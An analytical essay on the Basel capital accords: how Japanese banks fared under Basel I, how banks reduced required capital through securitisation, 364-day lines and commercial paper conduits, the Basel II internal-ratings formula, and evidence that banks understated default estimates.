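Another test is an event study, in which researchers estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the market and attribute any unusual movement around an announcement to the news. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, applied this method to 57 banks in seven countries and 18 announcements between January 1987 and July 1988. Shareholders of the Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effect on other countries' banks was not statistically significant. The Japanese banks' shares should have fallen if investors had expected the accord to remove those banks' funding advantage. Wagster concluded that the accord had not removed it.

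According to Jackson and colleagues' account of the study, investors may have thought the accord confirmed the market share Japanese banks had already won and calmed political hostility towards them. Part of the gain would then be relief, and the banks could still be worth less than if nobody had ever threatened them. But the 18 announcements Wagster studied begin with the American and British agreement of January 1987, which carried the threat of exclusion. His total already includes any fall in Japanese share prices on that news, so relief could explain the gain only if investors' fears dated from before 1987.

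The result supports the view that Japan gained from the accord, and it is the most direct evidence against Oatley and Nabors's claim that the accord took from Japanese banks to help American ones. But it is fragile. An earlier study by Wagster and two colleagues, covering 27 banks in four countries and 12 announcements, found that American, British and Canadian bank shares lost value but detected no clear effect on Japanese ones. Neither study found that Japanese shareholders lost. The later one had more data and a better statistical model, but Tokyo share prices were booming in 1987 and 1988, which makes normal returns hard to estimate.

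National discretion does not seem to have made competition much more uneven. *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) found that announcements about how countries would use their discretion changed banks' value but did not systematically favour any one country's banks.

### Japanese banks after the boom

Tokyo share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and had fallen by more than half by mid-1992. Japan had negotiated the right for its banks to count 45% of unrealised share gains as capital, so their capital fell with the market. In the earlier example, a bank that paid 10 for shares worth 50 could count 18 of its gain. If the price halved to 25, the gain fell from 40 to 15 and the amount the bank could count fell by 62.5%, to 6.75.

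Jackson and colleagues report that unrealised gains made up 93% of Japanese banks' tier 2 capital in 1988, 70% in 1990 and 40% in 1992. The banks cut their international business by 10% in 1993 and another 18% in 1994, while their lending to Japanese industry was roughly flat from 1994. American bankers who had complained about Japanese competition got some relief, but mainly because of the crash and bad loans in Japan. The accord contributed by letting Japanese banks count unrealised gains as capital, a concession Japan had asked for. This gives little support to Oatley and Nabors's argument, since the American negotiators had tried to limit that concession.

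The banks were also slow to admit large losses on property loans. Suppose a bank has loans of 100, all with a 100% risk weight, and capital of 8. If borrowers will never repay 5 of the 100, the bank's true capital is 3 and its true ratio is 3/95, or 3.2%. It can still report 8% until it records the loss. A bank can delay recording the loss by lending a struggling customer the money to pay interest on the old loan, so that the loan appears sound.

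The Japanese authorities also loosened the accounting rules. From March 1998 banks could value shares at their purchase price even if the market price was lower, and could count 45% of unrealised gains on land as tier 2 capital. A year later they could count expected future tax savings as core capital, although a bank receives those savings only if it makes taxable profits. The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported a capital ratio above 8% in March 1998, but the government nationalised it as insolvent that October.

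Parliament passed two rescue laws that autumn, one to deal with failed banks and one to assist troubled banks that were still open. Spiegel and Yamori (2001) studied share prices and found that investors expected the second law to help weaker banks disproportionately. Acharya thought this kind of support would undermine a common capital rule.

The accounting also casts doubt on some of the evidence that the accord worked. Van Roy found that weak Japanese banks increased their capital after 1988, but he had to use the capital they reported. If the banks had recorded their losses promptly, the increase would have been smaller and might have disappeared.

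The Ministry of Finance tolerated hidden losses at banks for most of the 1990s. This is further evidence that it accepted the accord under pressure, and against Tamura's argument that it did so to be firmer with its banks. But its choices then are imperfect evidence of what it wanted in 1987. After the crash, strict accounting would have forced it to close large banks or ask taxpayers to rescue them, so even a ministry that had wanted more capital might have preferred to wait. The accord left accounting to each country, so the other members could not make Japanese banks record their losses sooner.

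## How banks reduced required capital under the first accord

Japanese banks kept up their reported capital ratios in the 1990s by recognizing losses late, which overstated their capital. A bank can also raise its ratio by shifting to business whose risk weight is low for the actual risk. This reduces its risk-weighted assets, and so the capital it must hold, while its risk stays much the same. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage.

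Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied 126 large American and European banks, whose total assets rose from 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006. At a bank with capital of exactly 8% of risk-weighted assets, capital would have fallen from 4.4% of total assets to 3.6%. The same change would appear if banks had bought safer assets, so the particular methods banks used to reduce required capital are better evidence.

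Jackson and colleagues described four ways to reduce required capital: choosing riskier loans within one risk weight, selling loans but keeping the first losses, having a separate company make the loans, and protecting investors in ways that the accord did not count as a guarantee. The Federal Reserve economist David Jones, who took part in that work, used the same classification in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). On this view, a capital requirement works like a tax, and a bank will avoid it if the savings on equity exceed the legal and administrative costs.

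### Riskier loans at the same weight

Every company loan had a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a large, stable firm or a struggling one. Suppose a bank funds 100 of company loans with 8 of equity and 92 of debt that costs 5%. It can choose safe or risky borrowers.

| | Safe borrowers | Risky borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Expected losses | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Interest paid on debt | 4.6 | 4.6 |
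| Left for shareholders | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Return on equity of 8 | 16.3% | 23.8% |

The risky loans earn shareholders much more on the same 8 of equity. If the rule required 12 of equity for risky loans, shareholders' return would drop to 17.5% and the bank would have little reason to prefer them.

It is hard to say how often banks did this, because their accounts did not show how risky the loans within each weight were. Researchers had to infer a whole bank's risk from its share price. A study of 219 banks from 1987 to 1994, described by Jackson and colleagues, found that risk rose at American banks whether or not they had increased their capital ratios, and fell at Japanese banks, most of which had increased theirs. Jackson and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive. Van Roy found that banks under pressure from the accord did not take noticeably more credit risk, which also does not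 support the theory.

A bank could sometimes reduce its required capital by recording an asset in its trading account. A three-month loan of 100 to a first-rate company required 8 of capital. After an amendment to the accord in 1997, a bank that instead bought the company's three-month commercial paper (tradable short-term debt) and held it in its trading account needed only 0.25 for the risk that the company would get into trouble.

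### Selling loans but keeping the first losses

In a securitisation, a bank sells loans to a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. If the investors bear all the losses, the bank has less risk and should need less capital. But investors pay more for the securities if the bank promises to absorb the first losses.

A bank needed 16 of capital to hold a pool of 200 in company loans. If it sold the pool but agreed to bear the first 10 of losses, its requirement fell to 10, because the American version of the accord required capital equal to the maximum loss the bank had kept or 8% of the pool, whichever was less. The next table shows how the bank and the buyer might share the losses.

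| Kind of year | Probability | Total losses | Bank's share | Investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 9% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Very bad | 1% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 1.64 | 1.54 | 0.10 |

The bank still bears 94% of the expected losses, with 10 of capital instead of 16. That is enough to cover this pool, since the bank cannot lose more than 10 on it. The danger is that the bank can use the 6 it has saved to support another 75 of company loans, which may be riskier than the ones it sold.

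Banks could reduce their required capital much further by having the vehicle make the loans itself. Because the bank had never owned the loans, the American rules treated its promise to investors as an ordinary guarantee and required capital equal to 8% of the amount guaranteed. A bank that guaranteed the first 10 of losses needed 0.8 of capital, although it could lose the full 10.

Jackson and colleagues give the example of a bank with loans of 200 and capital of 24, which is a capital ratio of 12%. If the bank sells 40 of the loans outright, with all their risk, its ratio rises to 15%. If instead a vehicle makes 42 of the loans and the bank covers the first 2 of losses, the ratio is also 15%. A reader of the bank's accounts could not tell from the ratio which of the two the bank had done.

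Some protection for investors required no capital. For instance, the bank could agree that if too many credit card customers stopped paying, the vehicle would stop buying new card debts and use all repayments to pay off investors early. The bank would then have to finance its customers' spending itself, just as those customers were getting into difficulty.

By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had over $200 billion of securities outstanding from such programmes, not counting mortgages. On average, this equalled more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Canadian, European and Japanese banks used similar methods, often selling the securities in the United States. Banks had other reasons to securitise, such as cheaper borrowing and a wider range of lenders, so the total overstates the amount of arbitrage.

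### Credit lines of 364 days

Under the accord, the unused part of a two-year credit line had a conversion factor of 50%, but the unused part of a 364-day line had a factor of zero and so required no capital, even though the bank's commitment was much the same for the first 364 days.

364-day credit lines were rare before the early 1990s but soon became common. If the accord was the reason, their price should have fallen relative to longer lines. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, tested this on loans to listed companies. They compared the three years before 1993 with the three years from 1993, when the accord came fully into force for American banks. *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018), a summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that the fee on the unused part of short lines fell by 5 to 6 basis points relative to longer ones,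 or about 15% of the average fee. Plosser and Santos found no similar fall when they made the same comparison for lines of between one and two years, which gained nothing from the accord.

In the journal version, *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (2024), Plosser and Santos also found that banks with low capital would give up twice as much fee income to save a dollar of required capital. This makes it harder to argue that companies simply came to prefer shorter credit. Treasury & Risk's *A Little Basel Changes the Taste* (2005), an article for corporate finance staff, describes banks using the lines as loss leaders to attract large customers.

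364-day lines lost popularity after the Basel Committee published Basel II in 2004, which set a conversion factor of 20% for most of them. Plosser and Santos see this as further evidence that capital rules drove the market. But American regulators did not approve their final version of Basel II until November 2007, long after a 364-day line signed in early 2005 would have expired. Banks therefore had no immediate capital reason to stop offering the lines, which makes this part of the evidence weaker. The last part of Basel III removes the incentive to favor short lines by applying a 40% factor to short and long lines alike, according to Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026).

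The accord had a similar cut-off for loans to banks outside the OECD. A loan of 100 required 8 of capital if it ran for 13 months and 1.6 if it ran for 11. For loans to OECD banks, the term made no difference. Jackson and colleagues compared countries with equal credit ratings and found that a larger share of bank lending to those outside the OECD was short-term. Countries with the same rating can differ in other ways, but the finding gives some support to Rodríguez's view that such lending contributed to the Asian crisis.

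### Commercial paper vehicles

The zero charge on short commitments did the most damage when banks used it to guarantee their own conduits, vehicles that bought loans and securities, typically with three to five years to run. The conduits funded these purchases with asset-backed commercial paper, most of which fell due within 30 days, so they constantly had to sell new paper to repay the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which wanted safe investments. The amount of this paper outstanding doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the $940 billion of US Treasury bills.

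The funds bought the paper because a bank or another sponsor guaranteed it. Acharya and colleagues distinguish four kinds of guarantee. The last column below shows how much of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008.

| Guarantee | When the sponsor repays investors | Share of paper, January 2007 | Later default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | Unless the vehicle's assets are in default | 61% | 0% |
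| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the vehicle can first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also has long-term debt with no guarantee | 7% | 16.6% |

Only a credit guarantee required as much capital as keeping the assets on the bank's balance sheet. In most countries a liquidity guarantee required none, because regulators assumed it covered temporary cash shortages and not bad loans. Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that covered bad loans too, by defining default as a credit rating below investment grade or a rate of missed payments above a set level. Ratings and missed-payment rates usually change slowly, while half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors who saw trouble coming could decline to buy new paper, and the bank would have to repay them before the assets officially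 defaulted.

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 nearly ended the arrangement. Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and the American accounting standards board responded by making banks put many conduits on their balance sheets. The market stopped growing while banks waited to see whether their capital requirements would rise too. In July 2004 bank regulators let banks permanently exclude the conduits' assets from risk-weighted assets. The regulators also introduced a 10% conversion factor for liquidity guarantees of up to a year. A guarantee on $100 of company loans now required $0.80 of capital instead of zero, while the loans themselves required $8.

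The regulators had proposed 20%, the same figure as in Basel II. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) records that commenters called this too high in seven of the 13 letters the regulators received. One commenter warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign banks and non-bank lenders. The regulators said they generally agreed with these commenters and halved the figure. They also cited low past losses and the capital that banks chose to hold for these guarantees. The complaint about foreign banks had some substance, because most European regulators still required no capital for the guarantees. The common 8% requirement had not stopped competition over the rules for what it applied to.

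Sales of paper picked up again within months. Commercial banks' vehicles increased their outstanding paper with liquidity guarantees from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Other sponsors, which did not face the same capital rules, showed no such increase.

American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which would have applied to the conduits' assets once they were on the balance sheet. Many banks avoided this by selling an outside investor a note that absorbed a conduit's expected loss. Past losses had been so low that the notes were only around 0.1% of the conduit's assets, but under the accounting rules they were enough to take the whole conduit off the balance sheet. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books. Romano and Rodríguez both favour a leverage ratio because it has no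 risk weights for banks to exploit, but banks could still exploit the definition of an asset.

### Evidence that capital rules drove the vehicles

Acharya and colleagues found that banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. They found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which protected investors just as well but did not reduce required capital. A bank that only wanted to invest more through a vehicle could have used either kind of guarantee.

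Regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks there sponsored no conduits. These are only two countries, but they show that a regulator could close this gap without a new international agreement.

A third piece of evidence is how little banks earned from the vehicles. Deutsche Bank reported fees of €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion, and Bank of New York Mellon earned $3 million on $3.2 billion, or about 10 basis points each. Acharya and colleagues assume that equity costs five percentage points more than short-term debt, so funding 8% of the assets with equity would have added 40 basis points (8% × 5%) to annual funding costs. On that assumption, a conduit with full capital would have lost about 30 basis points a year, so banks would have had no reason to set one up.

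The calculation is less decisive for American banks that held highly rated securities. These securities had a risk weight of 20%, so by Romano's figures they required only $16 of capital per $1,000 even on the balance sheet. The extra cost of equity would then have been 1.6% × 5% = 8 basis points, so a conduit earning 10 basis points could still have made a small profit.

The same assumption affects estimates of the capital that banks saved. The table shows the estimated savings if all the paper would otherwise have required 8% capital.

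| Sponsor, January 2007 | Conduits' paper ($bn) | Tier 1 capital ($bn) | Saving as % of tier 1 | Capital saved ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachsen Landesbank | 12.5 | 1.3 | 79.9 | 1.0 |
| Westdeutsche Landesbank | 29.9 | 9.5 | 25.1 | 2.4 |
| ABN Amro | 68.6 | 31.2 | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.7 | 90.9 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| BNP Paribas | 11.6 | 62.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 30 largest sponsors | 861.5 | 1,124.0 | 6.1 | 68.9 |

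The actual saving was probably well below $69 billion, because some assets had low risk weights and some paper had credit guarantees that already required full capital. The saving was modest for most large banks, but a few smaller banks had guarantees worth several times their capital.

### Who paid in 2007 and 2008

On 9 August 2007, BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three investment funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Money market funds began refusing to buy new commercial paper from the conduits. The gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the Federal Reserve's main rate jumped from 10 to 150 basis points within a day. By December, the amount of conduit paper outstanding had dropped from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

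The guarantees protected investors, who were repaid in full on 97.5% of the paper. Sponsors had to take over assets at full price or support the conduits in other ways. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, could not honor its guarantees and needed a rescue on 17 August. Its conduits had issued so much paper that a loss of about 10% on their assets would have used up the bank's tier 1 capital.

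Nobody has published the total losses on conduit assets. Assuming loss rates of 5% and 15%, Acharya and colleagues calculate losses of $68 billion and $204 billion for sponsors, but only $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion for investors. State Street, one bank that did disclose its figures, lost about 23% before tax. The split between sponsors and investors is much more certain than the totals, because it depends mainly on which commercial paper defaulted.

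Bank shareholders seem to have understood that the banks would bear their conduits' losses. Over the three days around 9 August, the share price of a bank whose conduits had issued paper equal to its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with no conduits. There had been no clear difference in the previous seven months.

### Whether banks were correcting bad risk weights

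Jones partly defended arbitrage in his 2000 article. He argued that it can reduce the harm from a rule that requires far more capital than a loan's risk justifies, and that blocking it without fixing the risk weights could make matters worse. The original accord required capital equal to 8% of a loan to even the safest company. A bank that couldn't avoid this requirement might stop lending to such companies and keep only its riskier customers.

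The argument has some force for 364-day lines, because the bank can decline to renew one if the customer weakens and so takes less risk than with a longer line. The Basel Committee seems to have agreed, since Basel II gave most short lines a lower factor than long ones. None of the studies of these lines shows that they caused heavy losses.

Banks have a reason to correct only the risk weights that are too high. Suppose a bank has 100 of safe loans that really need 4 of capital and 100 of risky loans that really need 12. The rule requires 8 for each, so the total of 16 is correct. If the bank securitises the safe loans and keeps the first 4 of losses, its requirement for them falls to 4, which is the right amount. But the risky loans still require only 8, so the bank has 12 of capital when it needs 16. For securitisation to leave the bank as safe as before, regulators would also have to raise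 the requirement on the risky loans, and Basel I had no higher weight for them.

This defence is weaker for the conduits, because even the full 8% charge on the assets they held turned out not to be too high. Most of the largest conduits held assets with the top credit rating, for which 8% had seemed excessive. But if those assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, a bank needed far more capital than the 0.8% that American regulators required, and at the upper end even 8% would not have been enough. Some of those losses came from panic selling rather than defaults, but a bank that has promised to buy assets at full price bears both kinds of loss.

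Acharya and colleagues think a full charge would have helped mainly by discouraging banks from setting up the conduits. In 2004 the regulators had reasons to believe that 10% was about right, including their examiners' finding that it matched the capital banks held for these guarantees under their own internal estimates. But the banks had also underestimated the risk, so the regulators could not have discovered their mistake from those estimates.

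## How Basel II came to rely on banks' own models, and what followed

When American regulators set a low charge for liquidity guarantees in July 2004, they relied partly on banks' own estimates of the risk. Basel II, which the Committee had published a month earlier, gave such estimates a much bigger role. A large bank could use an internal model, its own statistical estimate of its risks, to set the required capital for most of its loans if its supervisor approved the model. Smaller banks kept fixed risk weights, which Basel II refined by using credit agencies' ratings for borrowers that had them.

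### The turn to internal ratings

The Committee hoped to end the arbitrage that Basel I had encouraged. If the weight on each loan matches its risk, a bank gains nothing by replacing safe company loans with risky ones. Daniel Tarullo, then a law professor and later a governor of the Federal Reserve, told the US Senate that supervisors found the old weights too crude to give a useful picture of a large, complex bank (*Hearing on the Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, 2005).

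Banks already used their own models to estimate the risk of losses on traded assets. In 1993 the Committee had proposed a standard method for these assets, but large banks objected, and in April 1995 the Committee agreed to let them use "value-at-risk" models instead. These estimate the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) points out that the Committee's trial of the models had produced widely different capital requirements for the same set of trades. A few years later, losses at Bankers Trust, an American bank, exceeded its estimate on five days in one quarter, when fewer than one such day was expected.

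In 1998 many large banks asked to use their full credit models in the same way. The Committee refused because the banks had too little data and supervisors could not easily check the models. Its June 1999 consultation paper proposed keeping a modified version of the old weights as the standard method, but also suggested that "some sophisticated banks" might use their internal credit ratings and, later, full models.

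The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) set out the detailed scheme, which aimed to make capital requirements more sensitive to risk and to give banks a reason to manage risk better. Banks would supply estimates for each loan, and the Committee's formula would convert them into a capital requirement. A bank using the "foundation" version would estimate only how likely each borrower was to default, while a bank using the "advanced" version would also estimate how much it would lose in a default.

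The Basel Committee said repeatedly that it wanted to keep the total amount of capital in the banking system the same. It also wanted banks to adopt the more advanced methods, which cost a lot to build, so it offered somewhat lower requirements to banks that did. It could do both only if other banks' requirements went up. The Committee reserved the right to multiply the results by a scaling factor if the total came out too high or too low.

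### The credit-risk formula

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the capital formula. Some borrowers default every year, and a bank covers the average loss through interest and provisions. It needs capital for years when losses are far above average. The formula estimates a loss that would be exceeded in only one year in a thousand, then subtracts the average loss.

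For a loan to a large company, the capital required per unit lent is:

*K* = [*LGD* × *N*((*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD* × *LGD*] × (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5*b*)

- *PD*, the probability of default, is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would fail to recover, estimated for a downturn.
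- *M* is the loan's remaining maturity in years.
- *R* is the correlation, which measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The Committee sets it between 0.12 for the riskiest companies and 0.24 for the safest.
- *N*(*x*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below *x*. *G* does the reverse, turning a probability into a point on the curve.
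- 0.999 is the confidence level, which leaves one year in a thousand uncovered.
- *b* adjusts for maturity, since the borrower on a long loan has more time to weaken. The Committee sets it too, and it is larger for safe borrowers, who have further to fall.

The fraction inside *N* comes from a model in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of the assets depends partly on the economy and partly on the company's own luck. *G*(*PD*) is the point on the bell curve below which the company defaults in an average year. The term with 0.999 puts the economy in its worst state in a thousand years, and *N* then gives the default rate for that year.

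The Committee set the other two terms as *R* = 0.12*w* + 0.24(1 − *w*), where *w* is very nearly 1 − e^(−50*PD*), and *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)². The table shows the calculation for two estimates, using a loan with a loss given default of 45% and 2.5 years to run.

| Step | *PD* of 1% | *PD* of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation *R* | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
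| Minus the average default rate | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Times 45% loss given default | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Times the maturity factor (1.26 or 1.33), giving *K* | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Times 12.5, giving the risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The last step converts *K* into a risk weight by multiplying it by 12.5, the inverse of 8%. The bank then multiplies the risk weight by the exposure at default to get risk-weighted assets. Exposure at default is the amount the bank expects the borrower to owe when it defaults, including anything the borrower may still draw from a credit line.

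Halving the default estimate therefore reduces the capital for this loan by a quarter. The effect is larger for safer borrowers. Halving the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight from 29.7% to 19.7%, a cut of a third, while halving it from 4% to 2% lowers the weight by less than a fifth. Estimates for safe borrowers are also the hardest to check. A bank with 200 such borrowers should see about one default every five years if the true rate is 0.1%, and one every ten years if it is 0.05%, so a supervisor could wait a long time to learn which estimate was right.

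The formula also gives a loan the same weight whatever else the bank owns. The Committee thought that accounting for the rest of the portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors, so it assumed that each bank's loans were well diversified. Supervisors were supposed to deal separately with a bank that had lent too much to one industry.

### The American impact study

In October 2004 the US agencies began a study that asked 26 large banking organisations to work out their capital requirements under the new rules. The results alarmed the agencies in 2005. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), total required capital would fall by 15.5% across the group and by 26% at the median bank. Tier 1 requirements would fall by 22% across the group and by 31% at the median bank.

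| Type of lending | Change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | −74.3% |
| Other home mortgages | −61.4% |
| Income-producing property | −41.4% |
| Small businesses | −26.6% |
| Companies, banks and governments | −21.9% |
| Credit cards | +66.0% |

These figures do not adjust for banks' loan-loss reserves. Calculated the same way, the total fell by 12.5%. It would have fallen by 21.7% without a new charge for operational risk, which covers events such as fraud and computer failure.

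The banks' estimates also differed widely. For ordinary mortgages, a quarter of the banks had average risk weights of 8.4% or less, and another quarter had 24% or more. A weight of 8.4% requires capital of about 0.7% of the mortgage, compared with 4% under Basel I. House prices were about to fall. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, told Congress that requirements differed greatly even for risks that seemed identical, and that all the agencies found the results unacceptable.

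The agencies attributed some of the fall to good economic times, which made defaults look rare. Differences in banks' data and methods explained much of the spread, and the rules allowed some of those differences. The agencies could not tell whether the study overstated or understated the capital that the finished system would require. The trade paper Investment Executive reported that the next international study found a smaller average fall, of 6.8%, for the largest banks in the G10.

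In 2006 the American agencies proposed limits on how far a bank's capital requirement could fall under the new method. It could be no less than 95% of the old figure in the first year, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. If total capital fell by more than 10%, the agencies would change the method. They would also keep the American leverage ratio. A number of banks asked them to drop these safeguards, arguing in part that foreign banks without such limits could lend more cheaply. The original accord was supposed to settle that complaint. Tarullo (2006), in *Hearing on an Update of the New Basel Capital Accord*, replied that if other countries applied the rules laxly, the United States should take the problem back to Basel rather than match them.

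### How far banks shaped the accord

Lall blames these results on regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests. In his account, the large banks got their way because they reached the Committee before other groups did. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for major American and European banks, had close personal ties to the Committee. Peter Cooke, the Committee's chairman when it wrote the first accord, co-founded the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel II, was a friend of the IIF's managing director.

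The IIF asked for more recognition of banks' own risk measurement in November 1997, almost a year before the Committee announced its review. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted banks' rating systems, but according to Lall, every Committee member had accepted their use by mid-2000. Small American banks joined the debate only after the 2001 draft, when an official of one of their associations found the modelling approach "already set in stone". Central banks in India and China complained that the rules favoured large banks from rich countries. At a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused five developing countries of trying to "derail the whole process".

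Lall thinks arriving early matters most when no parliament has to approve the result, because nobody can then reopen it. He describes a similar case involving credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The Committee planned an extra capital charge for them but dropped it in September 2001 after the derivatives dealers' association objected.

Tarullo's account gives supervisors a larger role. The large banks wanted full credit models, but supervisors devised a compromise, which the banks often criticised severely. The Committee spent three years changing the scheme in response. The banks warmed to it only when these changes seemed likely to reduce required capital substantially. Institutional Investor's *Basel under threat* also describes sharp differences between the two leading American bank supervisors, one of which, the Federal Reserve, was pressing for quick agreement.

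Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, tested the capture account using archives and interviews with participants. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but this did not always bring influence, and when it did, the rules sometimes became stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, and at the international level. A campaign's success depended strongly on whether businesses disagreed with one another, and campaigns worked only when several conditions held together.

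Lall has good evidence that the IIF lobbied for internal models before the Committee adopted internal ratings, but weaker evidence that the lobbying caused the decision. Supervisors had their own reasons to want finer risk weights, and they turned down the full models that banks preferred. The stronger sign of influence is that the Committee spent years revising its proposals in response to industry complaints and ended up with lower requirements, which it had said it did not want. Still, the banks' early lobbying did not decide everything, since the American floors of 2006 came after the accord was final, when Congress was holding hearings and the impact study had shown how much capital might fall. So the banks probably had more influence over the method than over how much capital it saved them, at least in the United States.

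### Whether banks shaded their estimates

A bank that reports a default estimate to its supervisor knows that a lower estimate reduces the capital it must hold. Economists have looked for evidence that this incentive affects the estimates banks report.

The most detailed study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted internal ratings, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, over several years. Until a portfolio was approved, the bank reported default estimates for it, but these did not affect how much capital the bank had to hold.

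The same company often had loans from two such banks, one in an approved portfolio and one in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. But the estimate was 22 to 29% lower in the approved portfolio, where it affected capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that this lowered the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

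Actual defaults in the approved portfolios were well above the estimates. Using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion to the capital required for these loans, an increase of 76%. The estimates for portfolios still waiting for approval did not have the same downward bias. An earlier version of the study by Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

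An unexpected recession does not seem to explain the gap, which appeared in every year up to 2012, including the recovery. Banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on the approved loans, which suggests that they knew the risk. The gap was largest where a low estimate saved the most capital, as with safe-looking companies. Banks short of capital tended to report lower estimates for the same company, and the overall pattern was stronger under the advanced method, which leaves more to the bank.

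There is little sign that banks simply rewrote their numbers, since estimates did not drop when an existing loan moved to the new system. The problem was worst among new loans. In 2010, the shortfall was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. For example, a loan officer might leave out bad news that the model cannot detect.

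The reform also gave large banks in Germany an advantage over small ones, although the agreement was meant to stop countries from favouring their own banks. Banks that adopted internal ratings increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not.

Mariathasan and Merrouche, in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), followed 115 banks from 21 OECD countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once supervisors approved a bank's models. Some fall would be expected, because the method is meant to reward safe lending. But the fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, which is more suspicious.

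In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos studied American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Across a portfolio, default estimates differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's tier 1 ratio by up to a third. The design is close to the German one, and the result is similar under different supervisors.

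*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined the trading risk that 18 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe reported between 2002 and 2012. If a bank reports its value-at-risk honestly, its losses should exceed the estimate on about 0.6 days in a quarter of 63 trading days. Losses exceeded the estimates noticeably more often in the quarter after a bank's equity had fallen. Underreporting was also more common when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

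The Committee ran its own check in 2013. It gave 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and large companies, and asked how much capital their models would require. A bank with a true ratio of 10% could have reported anything from about 8% to 12%, depending on whose model it used, although 22 of the 32 were within one point of the benchmark. In a wider sample, real differences in risk explained up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights. The exercise doesn't show that banks were dishonest, since some were well above the benchmark. But two banks reporting the same ratio could have true ratios several points apart solely because their models differed, which weakens the accord's claim to provide a level playing field.

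Together, the loan-level studies make a strong case that capital rules biased banks' estimates downward, especially at banks short of capital. They don't show that Basel II caused the 2008 crisis. *Basel IV Requires Serious U.S. Review* (Baer 2018), written for a bank lobby, points out that most American banks had not yet adopted Basel II when the crisis began.

### What Basel III repaired

Baer instead puts most of the blame on the instruments that the rules had counted as capital. These included subordinated debt, whose holders usually lose money only if a bank fails, so when governments rescued banks in 2008, much of this supposed capital absorbed no losses. Under the earlier accords, a bank could meet its requirement with common equity of as little as 2% of risk-weighted assets. Basel III requires common equity (CET1) of 4.5% plus a buffer of 2.5%, and a bank that dips into the buffer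 has to limit dividends and bonuses. Tier 1 capital must be at least 6% before the buffer. The largest banks must hold more capital than this.

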